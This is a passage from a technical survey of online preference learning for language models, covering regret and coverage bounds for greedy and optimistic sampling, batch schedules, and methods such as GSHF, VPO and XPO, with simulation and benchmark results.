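In the first round the gap is at most 1. Summing the rest uses 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(T−1) ≤ 1 + log T:

Regret(T) ≤ 1 + (26/β) · exp(1/β) · (1 + log T) · log(NT/δ).

T appears in both logarithms, so the bound grows like (log T)². Wu and colleagues call their rate log T, while Wang and colleagues use the more exact term "polylogarithmic".

This proof largely follows the one Wang and colleagues published in September 2026 for the same algorithm. Their proof has exp(2/β) where this one has exp(1/β), because they compare π_s with the learned policies of earlier rounds. Two candidate policies can differ from each other by twice as much in the exponent as either can differ from π0. This proof can compare π_s with π0 instead because π0 supplies one response in every pair.

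### The Eluder dimension

The original proof by Wu and colleagues takes a different route to the sum. Instead of averaging over past rounds, it asks how unfamiliar each new pair is. Write Δ(R) for the reward gap that a candidate R assigns to the new pair and Δ_i(R) for the gap it assigns to the pair in round i. The unfamiliarity of the new pair is

U² = max over candidates R₁ and R₂ of [Δ(R₁) − Δ(R₂)]² / (λ + Σ [Δ_i(R₁) − Δ_i(R₂)]²),

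where the sum runs over the pairs already labelled and λ is a small positive constant. U² is large when two candidates agree on nearly everything the judge has compared so far but disagree on the new pair. If the loop has already labelled exactly this pair n times, U² is at most 1/n.

The Eluder dimension d is the largest total of U² that any sequence of pairs can produce over T rounds, with each round counting for at most 1. Zhao and colleagues describe it as the number of times new data can surprise the model. If the reward is linear in k features, a label on one pair gives information about every pair with similar features, and d is of order k · log T. If every response has its own unrelated reward, a label on one response gives little information about the others, and d grows with the number of responses.

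The definition of U² means that the squared error of the fit on any new pair is at most U² times the sum of λ and the squared errors on past pairs, and the likelihood guarantee limits that sum. Adding up over all rounds replaces the U² terms by d. But d describes the pairs that the loop actually draws, so the proof must replace π_s by the current learned policy, at a cost of exp(2/β). The result is

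Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ).

Correcting the constant in the likelihood guarantee raises the factor from 4e (about 10.9) to about 104. The theorem in the paper's main text gives the factor as exp(1/β), but the proof in its appendix ends with exp(2/β). Wu and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for general preferences.

The version without d is better for flexible reward models, because their Eluder dimension d can be very large and the log T factor in this version is usually much smaller.

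### What optimism would change

Optimistic algorithms add a bonus to the fitted reward of each response. The bonus is large enough that the total is probably at least the true reward. In the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, the bonus is proportional to U, and the learned policy is the best one for the fitted reward plus the bonus. With numeric scores as feedback, they bound the regret by a constant times (1/β) · d · log(NT/δ), without the exponential factor.

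The exact formula for the gap involves all the policies π_s between π* and the learned policy, and the greedy proof needs an exponential factor to relate them to the policies that supplied the data. With an optimistic reward, the error h is never negative. Moving from π* towards the learned policy then shifts probability to responses with larger h, so the average of h² rises and is highest under the learned policy. The gap is therefore at most E[h²]/(2β), with the expectation taken under the learned policy, which the loop already samples from. If a response's error contributes much to this bound, the loop produces that response often enough to correct the error.

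A greedy fit can also underrate a response. After the unlucky first label in the three-response example, C's fitted reward was too low by 1. The best policy produces C 34% of the time, but the learned policy produced it only 3% of the time, so sampling from the learned policy rarely revealed the most harmful error. A bonus would have raised C's probability until the judge had seen it more often.

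Wang and colleagues extend the optimistic bound to Bradley-Terry preferences and compare it with their bound for greedy sampling. The greedy bound is smaller when exp(2/β) · log T is below d. For a reward that is linear in the 4,096 outputs of a language model's last hidden layer, d is of order 4,096 · log T. Ignoring constants, the two bounds are then equal at β ≈ 0.24, and the optimistic bound is smaller below that. For very small β, optimistic sampling also has a bound of order √(dT), up to logarithms, that doesn't depend on β.

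The drawback of optimism is that its bonus can be hard to compute. The bonus has a simple formula for linear rewards, but in general it requires searching, for every response, over pairs of reward functions that fit the data. Greedy sampling avoids this search by using the fitted reward function directly.

The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues is sometimes grouped with the optimistic methods, but its algorithm has no bonus. It first collects labels on responses from π0 and then samples from an improved policy. For rewards of a fixed scale, including those behind preference labels, it needs a number of labels of order

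max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) · log N.

Here D² is the largest squared disagreement between two candidate rewards on a single response, relative to their average squared disagreement on responses from π0. Poor coverage by π0 makes D² large, but D² is added to the number of samples needed and doesn't multiply the 1/ε term.

### How strong is the guarantee?

The exponential factor grows quickly as the penalty weakens. The table applies the bound derived above for one round, with log(NT/δ) set to 20. The last column leaves out the Eluder dimension, which multiplies the optimistic bound.

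| β | Largest ratio to π0, exp(1/β) | Greedy factor, exp(1/β)/β | Rounds until the guaranteed gap is 0.01 | Optimistic factor, 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | about 140,000 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 742 | about 39 million | 5 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 220,265 | about 11 billion | 10 |

With β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO recipes, the guarantee is useless in practice. A wider reward range makes it worse than the table suggests, because the guarantee depends on the range divided by β. A range of 5 with β = 0.5 gives the same ratio of 22,026 and raises the constant in the likelihood guarantee from 52 to about 45,000. Wu and colleagues leave open whether greedy sampling really has this exponential dependence or whether it is an artifact of the proof.

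At least part of the bound is slack. For the three-response example, with the 121 candidate rewards used earlier and δ = 0.05, the bound falls below the regret from never updating the policy (0.134 per round) only after about 900,000 rounds. The expected gap after n labels was about 4.7/n for large n. Summed over a million rounds, this gives a regret of less than 70, whereas the bound is about 123,000.

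The logarithm of N is another obstacle. If every setting of an 8-billion-parameter reward network with 16-bit weights counts as a candidate, log N is about 89 billion. Counting nearly identical networks as one would reduce this number, but the theorem's constants would still be far too large to explain how developers improve language models with tens of thousands of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest the fast rate as a reason for that efficiency, and the rate itself is consistent with it.

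#### The role of online collection

The bound does not show that sampling from the learned policy helps. The proof above uses only Var_π0(h), and that term would also appear if both responses came from π0. Wu and colleagues prove a matching offline theorem. If both responses in every pair come from π0, (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε labels are enough for an ε-optimal policy. The exponential factor is the same as in their online proof. In the three-response example, the learned policy's samples do help, but they reduce the expected shortfall by only a constant factor.

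#### Exact fits and exact optimisation

The theorem assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the reward is fitted exactly and that the objective is optimized exactly. Neural network training only approximates these conditions, and a fixed error in any of them eventually adds more regret than the logarithmic term. Logarithmic regret therefore describes at most the statistical part of the problem. For example, if the fitted reward is perfect but training always stops 0.01 short of the best objective, the regret grows by 0.01 per round and reaches 100 after 10,000 rounds.

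#### What the regret counts

The regret doesn't count the responses from π0. In the three-response example, π0 has a gap of 0.134, so counting its responses would add 1,340 over 10,000 rounds, while the learned policy's regret would be under 50. The omission doesn't matter if paid annotators read the pairs and users only see the learned policy. If the users are the judges, the total regret grows in proportion to T.

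Drawing both responses from the learned policy avoids this drawback. The expected squared error on a pair is then twice Var_πi(h), and the same argument gives a logarithmic bound, with exp(2/β)/2 in place of exp(1/β).

Regret is also a stricter measure than whether the loop finds the best response. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, points out that regret reaches zero only when the learned policy gives every response the right probability. He studies a loop that draws all responses from the learned policy but evaluates only the response that the fitted reward ranks first. If every candidate reward has a single best response that leads the others by at least a fixed margin, the expected total loss stays bounded however long the loop runs. This is because the chance that the fitted reward ranks the wrong response first falls exponentially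 with the number of labels, so the sum of these chances is finite.

The three-response example behaves this way. With 265 labels, the fit correctly ranked C first, although the policy's probabilities were still slightly wrong. The margin is a strong assumption for a language model, because a good answer usually has many near-paraphrases of almost equal quality. Kang's result is most relevant to a developer who uses the reward model to pick the best of several candidates.

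### Simulations

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimism on a small artificial problem. Each prompt was a random vector x of five numbers, each of six possible responses was a fixed vector a of the same length, and the reward was xᵀWa for a hidden 5 × 5 matrix W. The second response always came from π0, and β was 1. The optimistic version added a bonus, with a coefficient of 0.3 or 0.5, based on the fit's uncertainty about the difference between a response and a typical reference response. They repeated each run five times.

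Regret grew at a very similar rate with all the methods, and greedy sampling ended slightly higher than both optimistic versions. This agrees with the theory, which gives greedy sampling regret of the same order but with a worse constant. But as in the simulation with general preferences, β was too large for the experiment to reveal much of a weakness in greedy sampling. Further runs with β = 0.5 and β = 0.33 tested only greedy sampling, which still converged. The rewards may also have been outside the theorem's range, because xᵀWa averages about 3 when all entries are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, unless it is rescaled.

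Wang and colleagues varied the penalty much more widely, from β = 2 down to 0.0005. Their problem had three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, with numeric scores as feedback. They ran 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the optimistic algorithm when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was very weak, greedy sampling sometimes stayed with a poor response, and the optimistic algorithm did better.

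The two studies differ on which method is ahead at β = 1. They used different feedback and different bonuses, and an unnecessarily large bonus wastes rounds on responses that the data has already shown to be poor. Both problems are also small enough for π0 to sample every response many times, which is when a loop needs a bonus least.

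## How many rounds are needed when labels arrive in batches?

The logarithmic regret bound of Wu and colleagues applies to a loop that refits after every label. Developers who train in large batches must also choose the batch size and the number of rounds. Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun study this choice in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026). Their algorithm is iterative DPO that samples both responses from the current policy, uses π0 as the anchor and has no exploration bonus. Each round trains only on its own batch of n labelled pairs.

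They assume Bradley-Terry labels and policies of the form

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) · exp(θᵀφ(x,a)),

where φ(x,a) is a list of d numbers, or features, describing the response, and θ gives each feature a weight. The features are fixed in advance, and φ has length at most 1. Setting θ = 0 gives π0, and some θ* gives the best policy π*. The true reward is then βθ*ᵀφ plus a constant for each prompt. The distance from θ to θ* measures how far a policy is from the target, and R is an upper limit on the distance from π0 to π*. For a given reward, halving β doubles this distance.

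### Measuring coverage with features

A comparison gives information about a feature's weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage through the covariance matrix of the features,

V(π) = E[(φ − φ̄)(φ − φ̄)ᵀ],

where φ̄ is the average of φ over the policy's responses to the same prompt. For any direction u, uᵀV(π)u is the variance of uᵀφ among those responses, averaged over prompts. The coverage coefficient of π* by π is the smallest number C for which

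uᵀV(π*)u ≤ C · uᵀV(π)u for every u.

A large C means that the target's responses vary much more than the sampler's in some feature direction. C never exceeds the largest probability ratio π*/π, and it can be much smaller because data on one response also gives information about others that share its features.

In the three-response example, each response has its own feature, the largest ratio between π* and π0 is 3.4, and the covariance measure is 2.6. The measure was still 2.6 after the first 65 labels because the fit had moved the policy towards the wrong response. After 265 labels it was 1.2, close to the value of 1 for sampling from π* itself.

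### How one batch improves the next

Let C(r) be the worst coverage coefficient among all policies within distance r of the target. It equals 1 at r = 0 and is at most e^(2r). Suppose the current policy π_k is within distance r_k of the target, and let u = θ − θ* be the error after the next fit. The argument has four steps.

1. By the likelihood guarantee, the average squared error in the fitted win probabilities, on pairs from π_k, is of order d/n, up to logarithms.
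2. If rewards are bounded, the squared error in the reward gaps has the same order. The error on one pair is β · uᵀ(φ(a) − φ(b)). Both responses come from π_k, so its average square is 2β² · uᵀV(π_k)u.
3. By the definition of coverage, uᵀV(π*)u is at most C(r_k) times uᵀV(π_k)u.
4. Kim and colleagues assume that the features of π*'s responses have a variance of at least λ in every direction. The squared length of u is then at most uᵀV(π*)u/λ.

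Together these steps give

r_{k+1}² = ξ · C(r_k),

where ξ is proportional to 1/n, apart from a logarithm. If the batch is large enough to make r_1 well below R, every policy within r_1 of the target has better coverage than π0 is guaranteed to have. The next batch is more informative, so the radius shrinks again.

Take R = 5, use the upper limit e^(2r) for C(r), and choose n so that ξ = 1/22,026.

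| Labelled batches | Largest possible distance from the target | Limit on the coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 1.01 |

Further rounds barely help, because the distance can't fall much below √ξ = 0.0067. Only a larger batch lowers this limit. If all three batches came from π0, the same formula would guarantee only that the distance is at most 0.58, and reaching 0.0069 would take about 21,000 batches.

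The theorem's constants are far too large for it to be useful in choosing a batch size. With ten features, β = 0.2 and the most favourable λ, a batch with this ξ would contain about 5 trillion labels.

### The total number of labels

To reduce the distance to ε, online DPO needs batches on the order of max(R²/ε², C) labels and about ln(R/ε) rounds, where C now stands for C(R). If C is the larger term, the total number of labels is about C · ln(R/ε). These counts assume β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards within a fixed range. Without that assumption, the flat ends of the logistic curve add a factor of e^(4βR).

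Kim and colleagues prove that a learner that samples only from π0 needs at least about C/ε² labels in the worst case, however it fits them. Their proof uses a set of problems with a single prompt. In one version, π0 gives almost all its probability to one response and e^(1−R) to each of d others, while the best policy spreads its probability almost evenly over all of them. (R measures distance by summing the absolute differences in the weights.) With R = 10, a given rare response appears in about one of 4,000 pairs from π0, so comparing it 100 times takes about 400,000 pairs. With ten rare responses, a policy close to the best one compares each of them with a different response in one pair out of six, so 600 pairs are enough. If the fixed data come from another model, that model's coverage replaces π0's.

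The next table uses C = 1,000,000, R = 10 and β = 0.1. The label counts are orders of magnitude and omit constants. The second column converts the distance into a gap in the objective used so far, J(π*) − J(π), which equals β times a KL divergence of at most ε².

| Distance ε | Guaranteed gap, βε² | Only from π0 | Online, equal batches | Online, shrinking batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.01 | 10 million | 3 million | 1 million |
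| 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 million | 5 million | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 10 billion | 7 million | 2 million |
| 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 1 trillion | 900 million | 100 million |

Kim and colleagues call the difference between 1/ε² and ln(1/ε) an exponential separation, but it applies only to the factor that multiplies C. Once R²/ε² exceeds C, the number of labels grows like 1/ε² for both methods, and online sampling reduces it by a factor of at most about C/R², or 10,000 in this table. At a gap of 0.01, already small for rewards with a range of one or two units, the reduction is only a factor of 3 to 10.

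The last column uses a better schedule. To shrink the distance by a fixed factor, the batch size must be proportional to C(r)/r². With C(r) = e^(2r), this ratio is 881 at r = 5, 7.4 at r = 1 and 122 at r = 0.1. Most labels are therefore needed at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when the policy needs precision. If C(r) grows faster than r², the batches can shrink geometrically after the first one, with a single large batch at the end. The total is then about C + R²/ε², and the number of rounds is of order ln R, regardless of the final precision.

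### Can two rounds be enough?

The method of Zhao and colleagues, in which poor coverage adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it, uses only two batches. The first is sampled from π0 and is large enough to make the fitted reward accurate to within β for every response. An error this small can change the policy's probabilities only by a limited factor. The intermediate policy based on this reward therefore gives each response at least 1/55 of the probability it has under any policy between the final one and π*. A second batch, sampled from the intermediate policy, provides the precision needed for the final policy. Zhao and colleagues consider two batches practical because collecting human labels while the model is changing is expensive.

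Their first batch still depends on how well π0 covers the other responses. Kim and colleagues remove that dependence by taking half of each round's data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses. They compute this distribution before training, using optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that studies how to choose measurements that determine unknown quantities as precisely as possible. A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance. For d features, a 1960 theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz guarantees a design whose largest variance, suitably scaled, is exactly d.

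Preference labels require an extra step because they measure only differences between responses to the same prompt. The method first finds the best distribution of responses for each prompt, measuring features relative to their average under that distribution. It then chooses how often to use each prompt. The largest scaled variance of the combined design is at most d². In the three-response example, the design draws each response a third of the time, so the best response appears more than three times as often as under π0.

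After the first round, the design data limit the error on every response, which gives the new policy good coverage. The second round reaches the required precision. Each round needs about dR²/ε² labels, a number that does not depend on C or λ. An earlier algorithm, GSHF, used batches of similar size but needed about d rounds and had to recompute its exploration policy in each round.

This does not contradict the lower bound, which applies only to learners that sample from π0. The design can select any response, however rare. This is also its main weakness for language models, because computing the design requires the features of every possible response to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether one can avoid solving a separate problem for each prompt, and they did not test the sampler on a language model. The guarantee also requires ε to be at most about 1/d. With 4,096 features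 and R = 10, it applies only from roughly 7 trillion labels onward.

### Experiments with language models

Kim and colleagues tested ordinary online DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. The online version generated and labelled new pairs in each of five rounds, while the offline version made five passes through the first round's data. Across five runs, the online version clearly achieved higher reward and a higher win rate according to GPT-5-mini. The offline version stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

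They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on general conversation, with another 8-billion-parameter model as the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the starting model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Offline | Online, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% | – |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% | – |
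| REBEL | 33.9% | 40.8% | 43.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |
| REBEL with a calibrated reward | – | 39.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% | 44.1% |

Online DPO gained 7.9, 3.3 and 2.3 points in its three rounds and finished 4.2 points above offline DPO. The offline version did slightly better on two tests with fixed answers, ARC (65.6% against 64.5%) and TruthfulQA (57.2% against 55.5%).

The shrinking gains are consistent with the theory, but many other processes also level off. In the summarisation test, the online version used about five times as many distinct labelled pairs, and the chat comparison seems to have a similar imbalance, so neither experiment shows that online collection needs fewer labels. Kim and colleagues did not measure coverage or vary the batch size, so the experiments don't test whether a threshold exists.

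The other methods in the table use the reward model's scores directly. Preference distillation replaces each one-bit label with the win probability that the scores imply, and REBEL fits the policy's implied reward gaps to the score differences. Without label noise, the error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n, until the reward model's own error dominates. REBEL resets its anchor to the latest policy each round, so the policy drifts towards a single response per prompt. The calibrated version subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already absorbed. It improves steadily over five rounds, which fits the explanation that drift causes REBEL's decline after round 3, although that decline is only 0.9 points.

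### Fresh responses without new labels

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains the online advantage differently. In its version of online training, the reward model learns once from a fixed set of labels. The policy then generates new responses during reinforcement learning. The reward model scores these responses and the algorithm uses them to estimate the KL penalty, but the judge never labels them.

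Offline DPO controls the policy only on responses in the data. Suppose π0 produces A and B half of the time each and never produces D, and the judge likes A and B equally. A policy that produces A and B 25% of the time each and D 50% of the time has the same DPO loss as π0, because the ratio between A and B hasn't changed. But this second policy's KL divergence from π0 is infinite, so its objective is minus infinity. An online learner with this policy would generate D in half of its samples and incur the penalty immediately.

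Song and colleagues prove that such a failure is possible even if DPO's implied rewards are accurate on average for responses from π0. Ruling it out requires global coverage, which means that the ratio π(a|x)/π0(a|x) stays below some constant for every policy π, including bad ones. A language model gives every token some probability, so the constant is finite but enormous. Among the more than 10^112 possible responses of 24 tokens, π0 must give at least one a probability below 10^(−112).

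Online RLHF needs only local coverage, which limits the ratio for policies within a certain KL divergence of π0. The trained policy must score at least as well as π0 under the fitted objective. If the fitted rewards lie between −R′ and R′, its expected fitted reward can exceed that of π0 by at most 2R′, so its KL divergence from π0 can't exceed 2R′/β, and coverage of policies further away isn't needed. If the average squared reward error on responses from π0 is e, the gap in the objective is at most of order C·√e, where C is the global coverage coefficient for DPO and the local one for RLHF. If e is of order 1/n for n labels, reaching a gap of ε takes about C²/ε² labels. Zhao and colleagues later showed that about C/(βε) labels are enough under local coverage.

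Song and colleagues based a method called HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) on this explanation. It uses the DPO loss on the fixed labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from new, unlabelled responses. They compared HyPO with DPO on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 as the evaluator and three seeds per result.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL, DPO | KL, HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
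| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO did better on both measures but had a lower win rate than PPO had in earlier work. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, HyPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. These gains came without any new labels, so better-informed labels can't be the whole reason online training works.

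The two explanations concern different problems and can both be true. The theory of Kim and colleagues keeps every policy within a limited distance of π0. This rules out the failure that Song and colleagues describe, so the improvement in the theory comes entirely from labels on better responses.

### The size of the threshold

Neither theory explains why the coverage coefficient should be small enough for practical training. In the worst case, Kim and colleagues' C grows like e^R or faster. If the rewards of two responses to a prompt can differ by 2 units, R is at least 1/β. With β = 0.1, e^R is at least 22,000, about the size of one round in current recipes. With β = 0.01, it is at least e^100, and no feasible first batch would reach the threshold.

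Song and colleagues acknowledge that their local coverage has the same problem. A policy with a KL divergence of only 10 from π0 can give half its probability to a single response, making that response nearly a billion times as likely as it is under π0.

These are worst cases, and C may grow only polynomially with R when responses share useful features. A supervised fine-tuned model that gives good answers fairly often may be well above the threshold, which would explain why a few rounds of online DPO usually help. If good answers are too rare for the first batch to contain any, the learner has to find them another way.

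## When does the loop have to explore deliberately?

A loop without an exploration bonus can stall when the best response is so rare under π0 that neither draw is likely to produce it. Xie and colleagues prove this for online DPO using an example with only two possible responses, where the delay grows exponentially in 1/β.

### Two responses, one of them rare

The example has one prompt, with a common response that has reward 1/2 and a rare one that has reward 1. The reference policy gives the rare response probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between two policies, π0 and the optimum π*.

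Training starts from π0, so the first pair almost always consists of the common response twice. The label on such a pair carries no information, because the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy. π0 is therefore still one of the best fits, and the proof assumes that the learner keeps it, so the next round repeats the first. The chance that T rounds in a row draw only the common response is (1 − ε)^(2T), which is still about 37% when T reaches 1/(2ε), or ½ · exp(1/(8β)).

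During this time, the learner misses a large improvement. The optimal policy earns a reward of almost 1 and incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/ε) = 1/8, so its objective is about 0.875. The objective of π0 is only slightly above 0.5. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 1/8 for every β below 0.087, and the actual gap is larger.

| β | Chance of the rare response under π0 | Rounds without progress | Actual gap |
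|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 in 12 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 518 | 259 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 268,000 | 134,000 | 0.37 |

The reference policy in this example gets worse as β falls, so the table does not show that lowering β on a given model causes the delay. The value of β determines how rare a response can be and still matter. Moving to a response that has probability ε under π0 and is Δ better than the usual one incurs a KL penalty of about β log(1/ε), so the move improves the objective only if ε is above exp(−Δ/β). With Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, responses rarer than about 1 in 148 are not worth the penalty, and more common ones turn up soon enough by chance. With β = 0.01, the limit is about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. A weak penalty therefore makes the optimum depend on responses that sampling from π0 may never produce.

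The delay comes entirely from waiting to sample one informative pair. Once the rare response appears next to the common one, it wins 62% of the time, and a single win is enough to make π* the better fit. The example also assumes that the learner stays at π0 when both policies fit the data equally well. If it chose π* after the first uninformative label, it would find the better response in the next round. The assumption is realistic because a neural network that starts at π0 and trains on a pair of identical responses gets a gradient of zero and doesn't change. Xie and colleagues add that iterative DPO and offline DPO fail on the same example.

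### Does a reference response in every pair help?

Drawing one response from π_t and the other from π0 does not help in this example. Until the first mixed pair, the learned policy is π0, so this produces the same pairs with the same probabilities as drawing both responses from π_t. The reference policy does keep producing responses that the learned policy has dropped, but at a rate of one in 268,000, they are too rare to matter.

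This example is consistent with the logarithmic regret bound of Wu and colleagues, which covers the same loop, because that bound contains the factor exp(1/β). At β = 0.01 this factor is about 3 × 10⁴³, while the regret in the example after 134,000 rounds is about 50,000. With a constant this large, the bound's log T growth becomes informative only when T is larger than in any practical training run.

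The example also largely rules out the possibility that the exponential factor is an artifact of the proof. If we change the rewards to 1 and 0 and let π0 give the rare response a probability of exp(−c/β) for some c below 1, the gap is about 1 − c for small β, and it lasts for ½ · exp(c/β) rounds with a probability of about 37%. Since c can be as close to 1 as we like, a guarantee that covers every maximum likelihood fit, including those that break ties badly, needs a factor that grows almost as fast as exp(1/β). For example, with β = 0.1 and c = 0.9, the learner stays 0.13 below the optimum for 4,000 rounds with that same probability.

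### A second policy that seeks uncertainty

One remedy is to keep the greedy policy for the first response and choose the policy for the second response by how much the comparison would reveal. GSHF, an algorithm that Wei Xiong, Hanze Dong and colleagues published in 2023, does this for rewards that are linear in d known features. Let z = φ(a) − φ(b) be the difference between the features of two responses, and collect the pairs already labelled in the matrix

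M = λI + Σ z_i z_iᵀ,

where λ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty about the reward gap of a new pair is proportional to U, where U² = zᵀM⁻¹z. It is large when the earlier pairs did not vary in the direction of z. The second policy maximises this uncertainty relative to the first one, among the policies that could still be optimal given the labels.

In the two-response example, pairs of identical responses add nothing to M, so uncertainty about the gap between the rare and common responses stays at its maximum. The second policy therefore produces the rare response as often as it can, and the judge soon sees a pair with one of each.

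The method works because few of the pairs it labels can be highly uncertain when they are chosen. Labelling a pair multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + U², so every pair with U² of at least 1 at least doubles it. If features have length at most 1, the determinant can grow by a factor of at most (1 + 4T/(dλ))^d in T rounds. With ten features, λ = 1 and 1,000 labels, at most 86 of the pairs can be this uncertain. The same argument, applied to batches, explains why GSHF needs only about d rounds.

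Deliberate exploration is difficult with a language model because it has no fixed list of features, and searching over policies for the most uncertain one is impractical. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong and colleagues therefore pair the best and worst of several responses, a method Xie and colleagues describe as heuristic exploration. This increases the variety in each pair but does not remove the exponential delay. Eight draws from π0 are four times as likely as two to include the rare response, but at β = 0.01 the learner would still need tens of thousands of prompts.

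### Biasing the reward fit

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO) avoids computing uncertainty. Its reward fit maximises

L(R) + α · J*(R),

where L(R) is the log-likelihood of the labels and J*(R) is the highest objective value that any policy could reach if R were the true reward. Among reward functions that explain the labels almost equally well, the fit selects one that promises a high value. The number α > 0 sets how much likelihood it will give up for this.

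To fix the overall level of the reward, Cen, Mei and colleagues set its average under a fixed calibration policy π_cal to zero. This condition also makes the method easy to carry out. J*(R) is the average of β log Z(x) over prompts. Averaging the identity behind DPO, R = β log(π_R/π0) + β log Z, over responses from π_cal makes its left side zero, which leaves

J*(R) = −β · E_cal[log(π_R(a|x)/π0(a|x))].

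Maximising the biased likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the DPO loss plus αβ · E_cal[log π(a|x)]. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the calibration policy produces. (Reversing its sign gives a cautious version for offline training.)

VPO draws both responses from the learned policy. For linear rewards with d features, Cen and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

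exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), up to logarithms,

where C limits the length of the weight vector and κ is the largest ratio π_cal/π0. With C = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 163,000. The proof thus gives VPO no advantage over greedy sampling at small β, which is where a bonus should be most useful.

In a simulation with ten responses and β = 1, averaged over 50 runs, VPO had slightly more regret than the unbiased fit for the first 100 rounds and less in the long run. On summaries of Reddit posts, its win rate fluctuated more than that of online DPO but ended higher. The results were closer for general conversation, tested over three rounds with a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. VPO's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores were 22.5, 21.8 and 22.2, compared with 20.5, 22.1 and 22.2 for DPO, which Cen and colleagues took from another paper. VPO finished slightly ahead on MT-Bench,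 with 7.61 against 7.46.

### XPO

Exploratory preference optimisation, or XPO, combines a bonus of this kind with one response from each policy. In round t it draws a_t from π_t and b_t from π0, asks for a label, and chooses the next policy to minimise

DPO loss + α · Σ log π(b_i|x_i), summed over all rounds so far.

The sum is smaller when the reference responses are less probable, so the added term shifts probability away from the responses π0 usually produces. On average, the added term is the same as VPO's term with π0 as the calibration policy, apart from the scale of α.

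It may not be obvious why lowering the probability of reference responses is a form of optimism. The gap formula J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*) holds for any reward function. Apply it to a fitted reward R, with π0 as the policy that falls short, and write J_R for the objective under R:

J_R(π_R) − J_R(π0) = β · KL(π0 ‖ π_R) = −β · E_π0[log π_R(b|x)] + constant.

The constant does not depend on R, so making reference responses less probable is the same as selecting a reward function that predicts a larger improvement over π0. If the prediction is correct, the new policy is good. Otherwise, the new policy produces the responses that the reward function overrates, and the judge's labels correct the fit.

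In the two-response example with β = 0.01, the log-probability of the common response is about −37.5 under π* and almost 0 under π0. After the first uninformative round, the added term makes the loss for π* 37.5α lower than the loss for π0, so XPO switches to π* immediately. From then on, nearly every round compares the rare response with the common one.

The bonus must also be small enough for the labels to outweigh it. If the two responses were equally good, each mixed pair would count against π* by 0.031 on average, and any α above about 0.0008 would keep the learner on π* forever. In the theorem, α shrinks like 1/√T.

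#### What the bonus does to a third response

An algorithm can be optimistic about the reward function as a whole and still have no reason to try a particular response. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, suppose the first label has put A at 0 and B at 1. The best achievable improvement over π0 is then 0.235 if C is at 0 and 0.234 if C is at 1, so XPO's term gives no reason to try C. Raising C's reward would add little to the best achievable value, because B is already believed to be as good as possible, and would also raise the average reward of π0.

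This changes as further labels bring B down to its true value of 0.5. The predicted improvement is then 0.058 with C at 0 and 0.134 with C at 1, so the bonus strongly favours setting C to 1. In general, the bonus raises the fitted reward of a response only if the fitted policy already gives it more probability than π0 does, so the learner works through the promising explanations one at a time.

#### The guarantee

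After T rounds, with high probability, the best policy found so far has a gap of order at most

(V + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √(C_cov · log(NT/δ) · (log T)² / T).

Here N is the number of candidate policies, R_max is the range of the rewards, and V limits the size of β log(π/π0). The coverability C_cov is the smallest coverage coefficient that any single sampling distribution could achieve for all candidate policies. In the two-response example, a sampler that draws each response half the time has a coefficient below 2, so C_cov is at most 2 for every β. The coverage coefficient of π0 can be as large as exp(V/β). Replacing this coefficient with C_cov removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, so XPO is provably better than online DPO when β is small.

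The proof also explains why XPO draws one response from each policy. With a from π, b from π0 and the implied reward R_π = β log(π/π0),

J(π*) − J(π) = β · E[log π(b) − log π*(b)] + E[(R_π(a) − R_π(b)) − (r(a) − r(b))].

The first average is large when π gives the reference responses too much probability, and the bonus keeps it low. The second average is the error in the implied reward gap on the kind of pair XPO labels. Xie and colleagues say the second response can come from any fixed policy, or from an equal mixture of all the policies so far. Drawing both responses from the current policy can fail when β is small, even if π0 covers the good responses well.

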